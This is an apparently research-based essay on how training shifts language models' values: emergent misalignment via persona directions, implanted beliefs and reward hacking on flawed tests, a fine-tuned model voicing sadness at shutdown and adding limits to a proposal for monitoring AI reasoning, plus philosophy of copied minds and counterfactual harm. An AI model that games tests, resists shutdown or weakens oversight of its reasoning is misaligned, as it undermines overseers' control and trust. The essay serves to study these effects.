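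Later work traced the effect to representations of character that the models already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's activations before any fine-tuning. Replacing each activation h with h − BBᵀh, where the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors along these directions, removes the activation's component along them. Doing this throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the directions to the activations of a model that had never been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from the weight updates instead had almost no effect, which suggests that the misalignment depends on which character is active while the model learns.

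Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering single features in previously well-behaved models. They then searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make a model misbehave, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from them did. Perhaps a model can learn about villains from stories without acting like them, but training it to answer as a villain changes how it answers everyone.

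The model's earlier state also affects the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small amount of harmless training data can reverse the misalignment, even if the data are unrelated to alignment.

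On this account, fine-tuning mostly activates a different character and leaves the model's other characters intact. The diamond shard likewise stayed intact when a more active game shard outweighed it.

### Old bird names

In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

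A rough Bayesian calculation shows how so little evidence could have such a large effect. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one against a text being from the nineteenth century, and each old bird name is ten times as likely in a nineteenth-century text as in a modern one. After six names the odds are even, and after nine they are a thousand to one in favour. A modern assistant that uses old bird names would explain the data equally well, but pretraining text contains few writers like that. Gradient descent may well favour the explanation that pretraining made more familiar, though it doesn't literally do this calculation.

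The new assumption about the date should change some of the model's advice. Surgery was far more dangerous in 1860 than it is now, so a model that thinks it is 1860 should recommend operations less often, out of the same concern for the patient. But if it also began to approve of sending seven-year-olds to work in factories, the date would not justify that change. A person who woke up in 1860 would have to revise her beliefs about medicine and travel, but she could still think child labour was wrong.

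Old bird names, old medicine and old moral opinions tend to occur together in old books, so training on the names can't separate them. If a model's moral opinions changed with the date it assumed, they would be following this association between kinds of text, though the change would look like a response to new facts. Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing the model's answers to questions where the date matters, such as whether to operate on a patient, with its answers to questions where the date shouldn't matter.

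### Stated beliefs and later training

A model can also hold an implanted belief firmly in conversation without the belief shaping what it learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied this with reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in the check to get a reward without doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in other ways. A prompt during training that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent this broader misalignment, so they asked whether an implanted belief would do the same.

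Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended it in debates, and approved of its own hacks more than before. It had adopted the belief, as judged by the tests of belief depth that Slocum and colleagues developed.

Next they trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating. It became more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents. Average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs without them. The prompt did prevent the wider misalignment in models that hadn't read the documents.

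Jose and Stastny think the documents, despite praising reward hacking, may have strengthened the model's existing association between it and misalignment. When documents instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, which the model didn't already associate with it, the model adopted those stances as it learned to hack, as planned. The study used one base model and four or five runs per condition, and the documents alone had already raised one of the misalignment scores. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on interviews, because the model appeared to have accepted the intended belief in both experiments, and only further training revealed the difference between them.

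In other studies, researchers have successfully steered models' later behaviour by training them on documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the specification of their intended behaviour. Two models given the same fine-tuning afterwards could acquire different values, depending on which specification the documents described. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents about whether Claude tends to reward hack could raise or lower the amount of reward hacking, even though the documents contained no examples of it.

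However, these documents describe how the model should behave or does behave, so the model may be copying the description rather than drawing a practical conclusion from a new fact. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) avoids this problem by implanting only the belief that certain behaviours earn rewards, without ever showing a model acting on it. In early experiments, the belief appeared reliably in answers to direct questions but often didn't appear in tasks.

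### Beliefs about minds

Whether something has a mind clearly matters morally. *Consciousness Cluster* describes an experiment in which 600 training examples taught GPT-4.1 to say it was conscious and had feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. The researchers tested 20 preferences that the examples never mentioned. The model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said that AI systems deserved moral consideration.

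The model also acted on some of these preferences. When a simulated user invited it to edit a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring. But it did so only when asked to contribute, and it continued to help with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on related text about autonomy and self-preservation, and divided cooperative behaviour into parts, such as accuracy when a user disagrees and willingness to change an answer. These parts did not all change together, and the pattern differed between base models, so a general finding that a model remains cooperative may hide substantial differences among them.

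One commenter on *Consciousness Cluster* thought the model's new preferences were obvious consequences of its belief that it was conscious. Many people think conscious beings have moral worth, and moral worth brings claims to life, privacy and autonomy. But the model could equally have learned to play a conscious AI, a familiar character in fiction. A prompt telling the original model to act as if it were conscious had much stronger effects than the fine-tuning, which supports this second explanation.

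Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing the question of animals in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. They found a direction in the activations of three small models along which agreement with "I am conscious" increases, and added it while the models answered questions. The table shows how much mind the models attributed to various things on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, alongside the average answers of 500 people.

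| | Model before steering | Model after steering | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Other natural things | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |

The steered models' answers to 95 survey questions, including some about moral values, also moved closer to people's answers. So beliefs about minds and expressed values changed together, but the steering could have changed each directly, rather than changing the values through the beliefs. Oddly, the steered models attributed more mind to technology than people attribute to animals.

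### An experiment on animal pain

A brief search found no study that changes a language model's belief about whether an animal feels pain and then measures its moral judgements. Slocum and colleagues note that their work covers isolated facts and does not test normative beliefs. The animal-pain experiment would be fairly easy to run, since the technique and most of the tests already exist.

The first version could use an invented species of farmed sea snail, because plausible claims are easiest to implant and the model would have no earlier opinion to override. The documents would report only biology, such as injured snails giving up food to reach water that contains a painkiller. If the documents mentioned cruelty, welfare laws or anyone who stopped eating snails, the model could copy the moral conclusion instead of reaching it itself. A second version could use oysters, which the model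 has already read about, to test whether a new belief can displace an old one.

The most important control is a set of documents that describe similar experiments in the same style but conclude that the snails react by reflex and feel nothing. This control would reveal whether a model becomes more protective just because research on animal pain usually appears near writing about animal welfare. A second control should use documents about a morally irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the snails' blood. A third should use documents that state the moral conclusion outright, to confirm that the tests can detect a change.

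Researchers would first measure the belief with the tests of spread and pressure described above. Then they would ask the model whether it is acceptable to boil the snails alive, without mentioning pain. Finally, they would give the model a task in which it has to act, such as planning a restaurant's kitchen and ordering its equipment, with an electric stunner among the options.

The size of the change matters as well as its direction. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the snails feeling pain, and w the most it would recommend spending per kilogram to spare an animal that certainly feels pain. In the simplest case, it should recommend the stunner whenever the cost per kilogram is less than p × w. Researchers can estimate w beforehand by asking the original model about unnamed animals. If it starts to recommend a stunner that costs $2 per kilogram when the stated probability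 of pain reaches 20%, then w is $10. Documents that raise p from 10% to 80% should therefore raise the most it will recommend spending on the snails from $1 to $8 per kilogram.

| Outcome | What the model says about the snails | What it does in the kitchen | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value carries over | They feel pain, and boiling them alive is wrong | Buys the stunner at up to about $8 | Judgements about dogs and seaweed stay the same |
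| The value breaks | They feel pain, and needless pain is wrong | Boils them alive, or gives contradictory instructions | Mostly unchanged |
| Silent mis-extension | They feel pain, and boiling them alive is wrong | Buys the stunner at any price | It also refuses to cook seaweed, or cares less about injuries to the cook |

A restaurant that asked the model only for a kitchen plan would miss the broken value, but someone who also saw the model's opinions would notice it.

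If the model says that snails feel pain but plans to boil them alive, it may not have used the belief while planning, or the value may have failed to respond to the belief. A factual task of similar difficulty would help to distinguish the two. For instance, the model could plan an operation on an injured snail, where the belief implies that the snail needs an anaesthetic. If it orders the anaesthetic but no device to stun snails before cooking them, it can use the belief in practice and the value has failed to respond. If it orders neither, the belief is probably too shallow to test the value.

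People would be a useful comparison, because their values follow such beliefs only loosely. In an experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), telling participants that an AI called Corion was sentient raised its average sentience rating from 6 to 69. The effect on how they thought people should treat it was small and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054). *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) notes that many people recognize animals as sentient and still give them little moral standing. A model that learned about the snails' pain and went on boiling them might therefore have learned this pattern from human text. The estimate of w would help here, because it would have been low from the start if the model had never cared much about animal pain.

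## The concept of a person when minds can be copied

Documents about snails could change a model's beliefs about snails without changing its concept of pain. Copying minds would be a harder test, because it would unsettle the concept of a person, which the values themselves use. Most people think that killing a person is a grave wrong, that each person should have one vote, and that each person's suffering counts. If computers could run and copy minds, people would have to decide what counts as one person before applying any of these values.

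People have rarely had to decide which features make someone the same person over time. Whoever wakes up in Maria's body tomorrow will almost certainly have her memories, character and legal identity. Illness sometimes separates these features, as when dementia destroys someone's memories, but nobody has yet met two people who both remember one childhood as their own. The features occur together in nearly every known case, so those cases don't determine how much each one matters.

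### Five cases

Philosophers use imaginary machines to separate the features. In teleportation, a machine scans Maria's body, destroys it and builds an exact duplicate on Mars. Another machine could scan her without harming her and run a copy of her mind, called an upload, on a computer. Or it could destroy her body and start two uploads, which then live separately for a year. A thousand computers could run the same upload with the same inputs, so that every copy has the same thoughts at the same moment. Finally, a program could combine Maria's upload with that of a man called Tom into a single mind.

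| Case | Body | Memory | Character | Legal identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleportation | New | Hers | Hers | One claimant |
| Upload, original survives | Only the original has hers | Hers in both | Hers in both | Two claimants |
| Two branches after a year | Neither has hers | Hers until the copying, then separate | Close to hers, but drifting apart | Two claimants |
| A thousand identical runs | None has hers | Hers in all | Hers in all | 1,000 claimants |
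| Merged mind | Neither hers nor Tom's | Hers and Tom's | A blend | One claimant to two identities |

If having the same body makes someone Maria, she survives only in the second case, as the original. If having the same memory and character does, she survives teleportation, but in the second case both the original and the upload qualify as Maria. She can't be identical to both, because then they would be identical to each other, and they are in different places and will soon have different thoughts.

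### Organisms and streams of memory

Animalism is the view that people are human organisms. As Sauchelli explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, an organism can persist while its parts are replaced, as long as enough of its internal organization continues. Animalism gives a clear answer in every row of the table. An animalist could still care about Maria's upload, but as a new being who remembers her life.

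The usual objection involves a brain transplant. If surgeons moved Maria's brain into Tom's body and the patient woke up with her memories, many people would say that Maria had changed bodies. If machines instead kept her organism alive after she had permanently lost all memory and experience, Maria would seem to be gone. Such cases support the psychological approach, which identifies people with their minds. Sauchelli notes that its versions differ over which mental states count, how many must continue, and whether they must continue in the same brain. A version that requires the same brain has the same implications as animalism for all the copies in the table.

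Derek Parfit developed the most influential psychological account in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He distinguished connectedness, the direct links between a person at two times, such as memories and lasting intentions, from continuity, a chain of days in which each is strongly connected to the next. Suppose Maria keeps 99.9% of her links from one day to the next. After a year she has 69% of them, and after ten years under 3%, although each day is still strongly connected to the next. If she were copied and the two branches lost links at this rate independently, they would still share about 48% of the original links after a year, the same proportion Maria would keep after two years of ordinary life.

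Parfit's argument about splitting starts from the fact that people have lived with half a brain. Suppose that either half of Maria's brain could sustain all her memories and character, and that surgeons transplant the halves into two different bodies. If only one half survived the operation, whichever it was, Maria would survive as the person who received it. But both halves survive. She can't be both people, and neither has a better claim to be her, so strictly speaking she no longer exists. Yet her relation to each of them is the same as it would have been if the other transplant had failed. Parfit thought it absurd to regard a double success as equivalent to death. He concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called Relation R, rather than identity.

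Parfit used a different thought experiment for cases like the merged mind, which Moore and Gottlieb summarize in their course slides, *Never forget where you came from*. Surgeons replace more and more of a person, body and mind together, with parts modelled on someone else. At one end of the range the patient is clearly Maria, and at the other end the patient clearly isn't. Parfit thought that somewhere in the middle, whether the patient is Maria becomes an empty question, because someone who knew exactly which cells and memories the patient had would know everything there was to know.

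Moore and Gottlieb suggest in reply that a theory of the self may need to work only for events that can really happen to organisms. Perhaps no machine could ever make an exact replica of an organism. This is a fair defence of our ordinary concept as it applies to people, but it doesn't help with a mind that is already a program, since computers routinely make exact copies of programs.

### Two persons before the split, or a closest continuer

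The philosopher David Lewis tried to preserve the idea that identity is what matters. In his view, a person is a whole life, made up of all the stages that belong together. If Maria is going to split, two lives share their stages until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Each branch belongs to a person who existed all along and survives the split.

On Lewis's account, the number of people in a room today depends on what a surgeon does tomorrow. Lewis could soften this consequence by counting the two persons as one while they share their stages. But Kowalczyk (2020) argues in *Persons, Populations, and Value* that almost any account of identity, including Lewis's, makes identity depend implausibly on outside facts when people split, and that nothing morally important can depend on outside facts in that way. For example, if Maria has a toothache before she splits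 into a thousand people, Lewis's theory implies that a thousand persons have it, but it would be strange to treat the toothache as a thousand times as urgent.

Robert Nozick held that Maria should care chiefly about her closest continuer. If the original survives the scan, the upload deserves only some of her concern, but if the original dies, the upload deserves all of it. *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem* (Labukt, 2025) tests this view with a thought experiment. A scan will make a replica of you on Mars and kill you within a week. A demon plans to torture the replica for a day, two weeks from now. He offers to do it in two days instead if he can also torture you for two hours immediately. On Nozick's view you have a selfish reason to accept, because you will still be alive in two days, so the replica won't yet be your closest continuer. Accepting looks absurd, which makes this a strong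 example against Nozick's view.

Labukt concludes that people have little or no selfish reason to care about a replica. He doubts that replacing the body one molecule at a time, all within a tenth of a second, would give them more reason to care, since this differs from replication only in the size of the pieces. He argues that if fast replacement weakens selfish reasons, so does the slow replacement that goes on in every living body. On the version of this view he finds most plausible, our selfish reasons to care about our own future become significantly weaker within months and negligible within years.

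The argument can also be reversed. Anyone who is sure that saving for retirement makes sense, and who agrees that gradual and sudden replacement don't differ in any way that matters, should conclude that replicas deserve concern too. Karnofsky argues roughly this way in *What counts as death?* He regards himself as replaced by a new person at every moment and cares about his future selves for the same sorts of reasons he cares about friends, so teleportation doesn't trouble him. If each half of his brain were joined to half of another person's, he would care about the two resulting people more than about strangers, but less than about himself an hour from now. His view therefore gives a definite answer about merged minds, unlike views that require a yes or no.

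### What philosophers think

In a 2009 survey, 931 philosophers answered a question about whether teleportation with new matter is survival or death. Carroll (2009) reports in *Who Are You?* that they split almost evenly. A larger survey in 2020 included the same question and another about replacing the brain with a digital emulation.

| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
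| Teleportation, 2009 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Teleportation, 2020 | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Digital emulation, 2020 | 28% | 54% | 18% |

The rise in "death" doesn't show that philosophers changed their minds, because the second survey covered many more departments and left out people who skipped the question, whom the first had counted under "other". In 2020, 44% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 19% a biological one, yet only 28% thought that a person would survive emulation. Some who hold the psychological view presumably doubt that a computer would have the right kind of mind, or any mind at all. Only 39% agreed that some future AI systems would be conscious.

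An AI trained on what philosophers write about persons would therefore find no consensus to learn. Adopting the most common view wouldn't help much either, since the leading view on teleportation has 40% support and leads only because a quarter of the respondents rejected the choice or gave another answer.

### Is deleting a copy a death?

Suppose a computer copies Maria's upload on Monday morning, runs both copies until the evening and then deletes one. An animalist would say that Maria doesn't die, because neither copy was ever her, but that one of two new beings may have died. On Lewis's view, one of two persons dies, no matter how briefly the copies ran separately. On Parfit's view, the loss is about as bad as forgetting a day.

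The loss grows the longer the copies stay apart. After a year, the deleted branch might have a marriage and a half-written book that the other knows nothing about. Karnofsky thinks his own death would be bad mainly because it would end his projects and relationships. By that standard, deletion gets gradually worse as a branch acquires projects of its own, and there is no particular moment when it becomes a death.

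Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a digital inspector could search a private computer for crimes, report its findings and then discard its memories of the search to protect privacy. One way to do this is to save the inspector's state, let it work for a day, and restore the saved state. Another is to copy the inspector, let the copy work for a day, and delete the copy. The computer might carry out exactly the same steps in both cases, storing one state of the inspector while another runs and is then erased. Most people would probably call the first amnesia and the second killing. An AI that had learned its concept of death from ordinary human cases could give either verdict, depending on how its instructions described the process.

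When developers release a new version of a program, they usually retire the old one. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the same practice, applied to digital minds, could produce vast numbers of short lives. These minds would be mature from the start and able to live a long time, but most would last only until a more productive version replaced them. If dying young is a serious deprivation, they would have a strong claim to extra resources to stay alive. That claim assumes that the replacement is someone else. Shulman and Bostrom concede in a footnote that even an exact copy might be either a new person or another instance of the old one.

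A deleted mind with a complete backup may have lost only time, if someone eventually runs it again. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the states of early AI systems so that they can receive benefits later, and they compare the emulation of a human brain to waking from a coma. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists as an open question what counts as death for a being that can branch and be restored from an earlier state.

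Whether a successor counts as the same person can also determine which of two histories is better. If a computer can support 80 good years of life, each worth one unit of wellbeing, it could run one mind for all 80 years, or delete that mind after 40 and run a successor for the rest. Both histories contain 80 units in total. But under average utilitarianism, an outcome's value is the average wellbeing of the people in it, so the first history has a value of 80 and the second has a value of 40 if the successor is a different person. If the successor is the same person, both have a value of 80. Kowalczyk rejects theories with this feature because he thinks value can't depend on how moments of experience are grouped into lives.

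### A thousand votes, or a thousand toothaches

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Under that rule, a digital citizen in a town of 10,000 voters could outvote everyone else by making 10,001 copies of itself just before an election.

Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would accept if humans could duplicate themselves. They expect that countries would change their constitutions, for instance to require anyone who makes copies to share a single vote with them. A similar rule for digital minds would then not be discrimination. The rule works well for copies made on the eve of an election. After twenty years apart, however, two copies might have different jobs, friends and politics, and half a vote each would look unfair, since parents don't have to share their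 votes with their grown-up children.

Some people would apply the same rule to moral weight, giving everyone one share at birth that their copies would have to divide. This would stop anyone from gaining moral importance by copying themselves. But a vote is a share of control over a common decision, which a group can divide, while pain isn't a share of anything. If a thousand copies of Maria each had a toothache, the rule would count each toothache as a thousandth of an ordinary one, although it would hurt just as much.

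Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" experience as one. A thousand identical runs of Maria with a toothache would then be a thousand times as bad as one run. This seems more plausible than the view that exact repetition adds nothing, at least when the runs are clearly separate. If exact repetition added nothing, an engineer could make one run's pain begin to count by changing one word that the run hears, even though the pain felt the same as before.

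Two runs of the same mind may not be clearly separate. Bostrom and Shulman specify that the runs must be independent. Some computers guard against errors by performing each step on three processors and taking the majority result. If a mind in pain ran on such a computer, there might be three times as much pain, or the same amount on more reliable hardware.

It is already unclear how to count minds in today's language models, if they have any. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates for the thing that would have a mind if a language model had one, and treats coherence in desires or values as an important test. One philosopher it discusses thinks that, if anything here is conscious, the only plausible candidates are the physical machines and the single passes through the network, where each pass produces one piece of text. If ten machines run 1,000 conversations of 2,000 pieces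 each, the number of minds could be one (counting by shared character), ten (by machine), 1,000 (by conversation) or two million (by pass). A rule that protected every mind equally would have very different consequences in each case.

The count also affects how resources are distributed. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year. Getting 120 months of life instead of one would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy was scarce. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that their essay conflates two claims, that one digital mind could have stronger interests than a human and that many could collectively. For identical copies, the distinction depends on what a person is. If ten copies are ten people, the claim is collective,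 but if they are one person running ten times, it is about an individual who gets ten times as much from the same energy.

The essay also describes a compromise that doesn't depend on the answer. Judged by total welfare, giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans would be almost as good as giving digital minds everything. If digital minds made the economy many orders of magnitude larger, that 0.01% could also make humans very rich.

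### Persons as sets of parts

To handle copied minds, designers might replace the everyday concept of a person with a list of mental parts. The list would also determine how much to care about chimpanzees, an example used in LessWrong's article on ontology identification. Chimpanzees can plan and seem to feel empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes than people and lack recursive language, which can place one sentence inside another.

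Suppose an AI's designers give equal weight to planning, empathy and recursive language, and count anything that scores at least 0.6 as a person. Maria's upload has all three abilities and scores 1. A chimpanzee has only the first two and scores 0.67, so it is also a person. If language instead has a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, the upload still scores 1, but the chimpanzee scores 0.5 and isn't a person. The designers might test both definitions on every upload, branch and copy they could think of and get the same results. They could then choose either definition for its simplicity, without realizing that they were also deciding whether chimpanzees are persons.

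Newborn babies would not count as persons under either definition, and the designers would surely notice that. Chimpanzees are more worrying because neither counting them as persons nor excluding them looks like an obvious mistake.

### Which part of the concept survives copying

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate natural latents with gases and coins, but applying their conditions to persons helps show what copying breaks. Maria behaves in much the same way on Monday and Thursday, and her memories and character explain most of the similarity (mediation). A friend who spent either day with her could also work out much of what those memories and traits are (redundancy). They therefore come fairly close to meeting both conditions. In ordinary life they also distinguish Maria from everyone else, so either "her character and past" or "the same individual" can be used to identify her.

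Now suppose two branches live apart for a year. Maria may already play the cello when the copying takes place. During the year, the left branch may learn Portuguese, and the right branch may learn to sail. Each of these three possibilities has an even chance, independent of the others, and anyone who spends a day with a branch discovers its skills.

| Days compared | What they have in common |
|---|---|
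| Monday and Thursday, left branch | Cello and Portuguese |
| Monday and Thursday, right branch | Cello and sailing |
| Any left day and any right day | Cello |

For one day from each branch, the fact about the cello is an exact natural latent, because it can be learned from either day and explains everything the two days share. No variable meets these conditions for all four days together. It would have to be learnable from each day alone, and only the fact about the cello is. But the left branch's two days also agree about Portuguese, so knowing about the cello leaves one bit of what they share unexplained. Adding Portuguese and sailing to the variable would explain everything, but a day from the left branch wouldn't show whether the right branch can sail.

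The shared past therefore still meets the conditions across the two branches, but "the same individual", which used to connect any two of Maria's days, no longer does. Someone who values Maria's knowledge of the cello can value it in both branches. Her debts, her marriage and any prison sentence assumed a single individual, so people would have to decide what should happen to them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies could share some rights and responsibilities. They observe that copies can resemble each other more closely than a person resembles her much younger self, and the law holds people responsible for what they did long ago.

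Natural latents don't determine whether the toothache in the thousand identical runs counts once or a thousand times. Everything the runs have in common can be learned from any one of them, so the conditions for a natural latent pick out a single pattern.

### How language models judge digital minds

If developers ask a language model for its verdicts on these cases, its answers may owe more to its training than to any reasoning about persons. When Kim and colleagues questioned models without assigning them a persona, the models' answers about whether chatbots are conscious resembled their answers about whether they themselves are. The models attributed more consciousness both to chatbots and to themselves when the researchers steered them towards claiming consciousness, and also when the researchers suppressed part of their safety training. So training a model to deny that it is conscious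 may also shape its views about other digital minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that developers have an incentive to shape an AI's stated beliefs in ways that play down awkward questions about moral status.

Such judgements could spread to users. In an experiment, people valued hypothetical digital humans much less than chimpanzees. After a four-round conversation in which GPT-4o argued that digital humans are sentient and have moral status, participants valued them significantly more. The change doesn't show that participants had found a better concept of a person, and a model that argued the opposite might have led them to value digital humans even less.

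*MORU a benchmark for generalized moral compassion* presents models with morally uncertain scenarios about aliens, digital minds and vulnerable humans to test whether their compassion is general or limited to cases close to those in their training data. For example, a model that has learned to care about pigs might come to care about dogs too without becoming any kinder to people.

A test of compassion could miss a confused concept of a person, because a model might be kind to every copy it recognized as someone and not recognize the rest. To test for this confusion, researchers could use the example of the digital inspector. They could describe the same sequence of computer operations to a model, once as restoring a mind to its saved state and once as deleting a copy, and ask each time whether anyone had died. They could then vary how long the inspector had worked, from a minute to ten years,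 and whether it wanted to keep its memories. If the model's answer changed with the wording but hardly at all with the length of time or the inspector's wishes, the model would be responding to the words "delete" and "restore" rather than to what the inspector stood to lose.

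## The concept of harm when the causal model is refined

Even if everyone agreed that a deleted copy of Maria was a person, they would still have to decide whether the deletion harmed her. On the most widely held account of harm, that depends on how her life would otherwise have gone. If the computer was about to catch fire and destroy her anyway, she may have lost only a few seconds of life. Nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, so people work it out from a causal model, the part of a world model that represents what causes what. An agent that wants to avoid harming people will therefore change some of its judgments about harm when its causal model changes, even if it still wants the same things.

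### Worse off than otherwise

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone overall if things go worse for her than they would have gone without it:

harm = max(0, well-being without the event − well-being with it)

One difficulty is pre-emption. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack had not, so the heart attack leaves him no worse off, and the formula gives a harm of 0. But the heart attack did kill him, and most people would say that it harmed him.

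Under the formula, a choice can also count as harm when it seems harmless. For example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would have been if Batman had given him the clubs, but most people would say that Batman failed to benefit him, not that he harmed him.

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem concerns people who would not otherwise have existed. Suppose a woman is taking a medicine that would give any child she conceived now a painful illness. If she stopped and waited three months, she would have a healthy child, but it would be a different child, from a different egg and sperm. She doesn't wait, and her daughter has the illness but also a life well worth living. The daughter is no worse off than she would otherwise have been, because otherwise she would not have existed. Justin Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual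 Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) includes this problem among five serious objections to the account.

One response is to drop the comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Elizabeth Harman counts causing someone pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death as harm regardless. Her account covers the daughter's illness and Batman's heart attack. But Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, point out that a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings harms the winner, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state to be in.

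Bradley concluded in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that the counterfactual account was the most plausible one but that pre-emption and omission were fatal to it. He called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and advised philosophers to leave it out of moral theory. In reply, Hanna defended the account against both problems. A later paper, *Harm*, argues that his defence fails and that both problems have the same source in the account. Others have proposed new definitions. *What it means for an event to harm* measures harm against a baseline in the person's past, and *A Simple Analysis of Harm* offers an alternative to both the counterfactual account and the view that harming means causing a bad state.

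Lawmakers and engineers can't easily follow Bradley's advice, though it may suit philosophers. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's proposal for its AI Act.

### Two causal models of the same trial

Suppose doctors test a drug for a dangerous disease. Half of the patients who take it survive, and so do half of those who don't. Let X be 1 if a patient takes the drug and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. Let U be a hidden feature of the patient, as likely to be 0 as 1. Two causal models fit the trial:

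Model A: Y = U

Model B: Y = X xor U

The xor function gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. In model A, the drug does nothing. In model B, it saves every patient who would have died and kills every patient who would have lived.

| Kind of patient | Share in model A | Share in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with or without the drug | 50% | 0% |
| Dies with or without the drug | 50% | 0% |
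| Survives only with the drug | 0% | 50% |
| Survives only without the drug | 0% | 50% |

Both models predict that half of each group will survive. A larger trial would not show which model is right, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it. Yet if everyone takes the drug, it harms nobody in model A and half the patients in model B.

These models are the two extremes, and the trial is compatible with the drug harming any share of patients from 0 to 50%. If a patient's outcome with the drug were independent of their outcome without it, each row of the table would contain 25% of the patients, so the drug would harm a quarter of them. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, an action's expected harm can differ between two environments even if every action has the same distribution of outcomes in both.

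Evidence for one model over the other has to come from outside the trial. Biologists might discover that U is a gene that determines whether the body turns the drug into a cure or a poison. An AI doctor that had used model A would then conclude that it had been killing patients, although its predicted survival rates would not have changed. Its concern for patients would have carried over, as the cook's concern for animals did when she learned that lobsters feel pain. However, if the AI wrongly switched from model B to model A, it would stop seeing those deaths as harm, and checking its survival forecasts would not reveal the mistake because they would be as accurate as before.

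The natural latent theorem seems to offer no protection here, though this is an inference from the theorem's assumptions, and Wentworth and Lorell don't state it. The theorem concerns variables that explain what observable things have in common. In this trial, X and Y have nothing in common, because knowing whether a patient took the drug doesn't help predict survival. The only natural latent over them is a constant, which carries no information about U. Suppose Alice uses model A, Bob uses model B, and a patient who took the drug dies. Alice infers that U was 0 and that the patient would have died anyway. Bob infers that U was 1 and that the drug killed the patient. If two separate blood tests could each reveal the gene, U would be a natural latent over the test results and Alice and Bob would have to agree about it, but the tests would also have shown which model was right.

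### Harm measured from a default action

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a definition that a machine can use. An agent takes action a, and outcome y follows. Let ā be a default action for comparison, such as giving no treatment, and let u be the person's utility function. The harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max(0, u(ā, y*) − u(a, y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. The probability of each y* depends on what actually happened, because a patient's death under treatment is evidence about how that patient would have done without treatment. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

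The main example from Richens and colleagues is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are equal, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 harms the allergic patients who would have recovered untreated, who are 10% of all patients (0.2 × 0.5).

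That multiplication assumes that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would recover without treatment. Treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients if everyone with the allergy would have recovered untreated, and nobody if none of them would have. It would save 80% either way, so the 10% comes from the causal model and not from the mortality figures.

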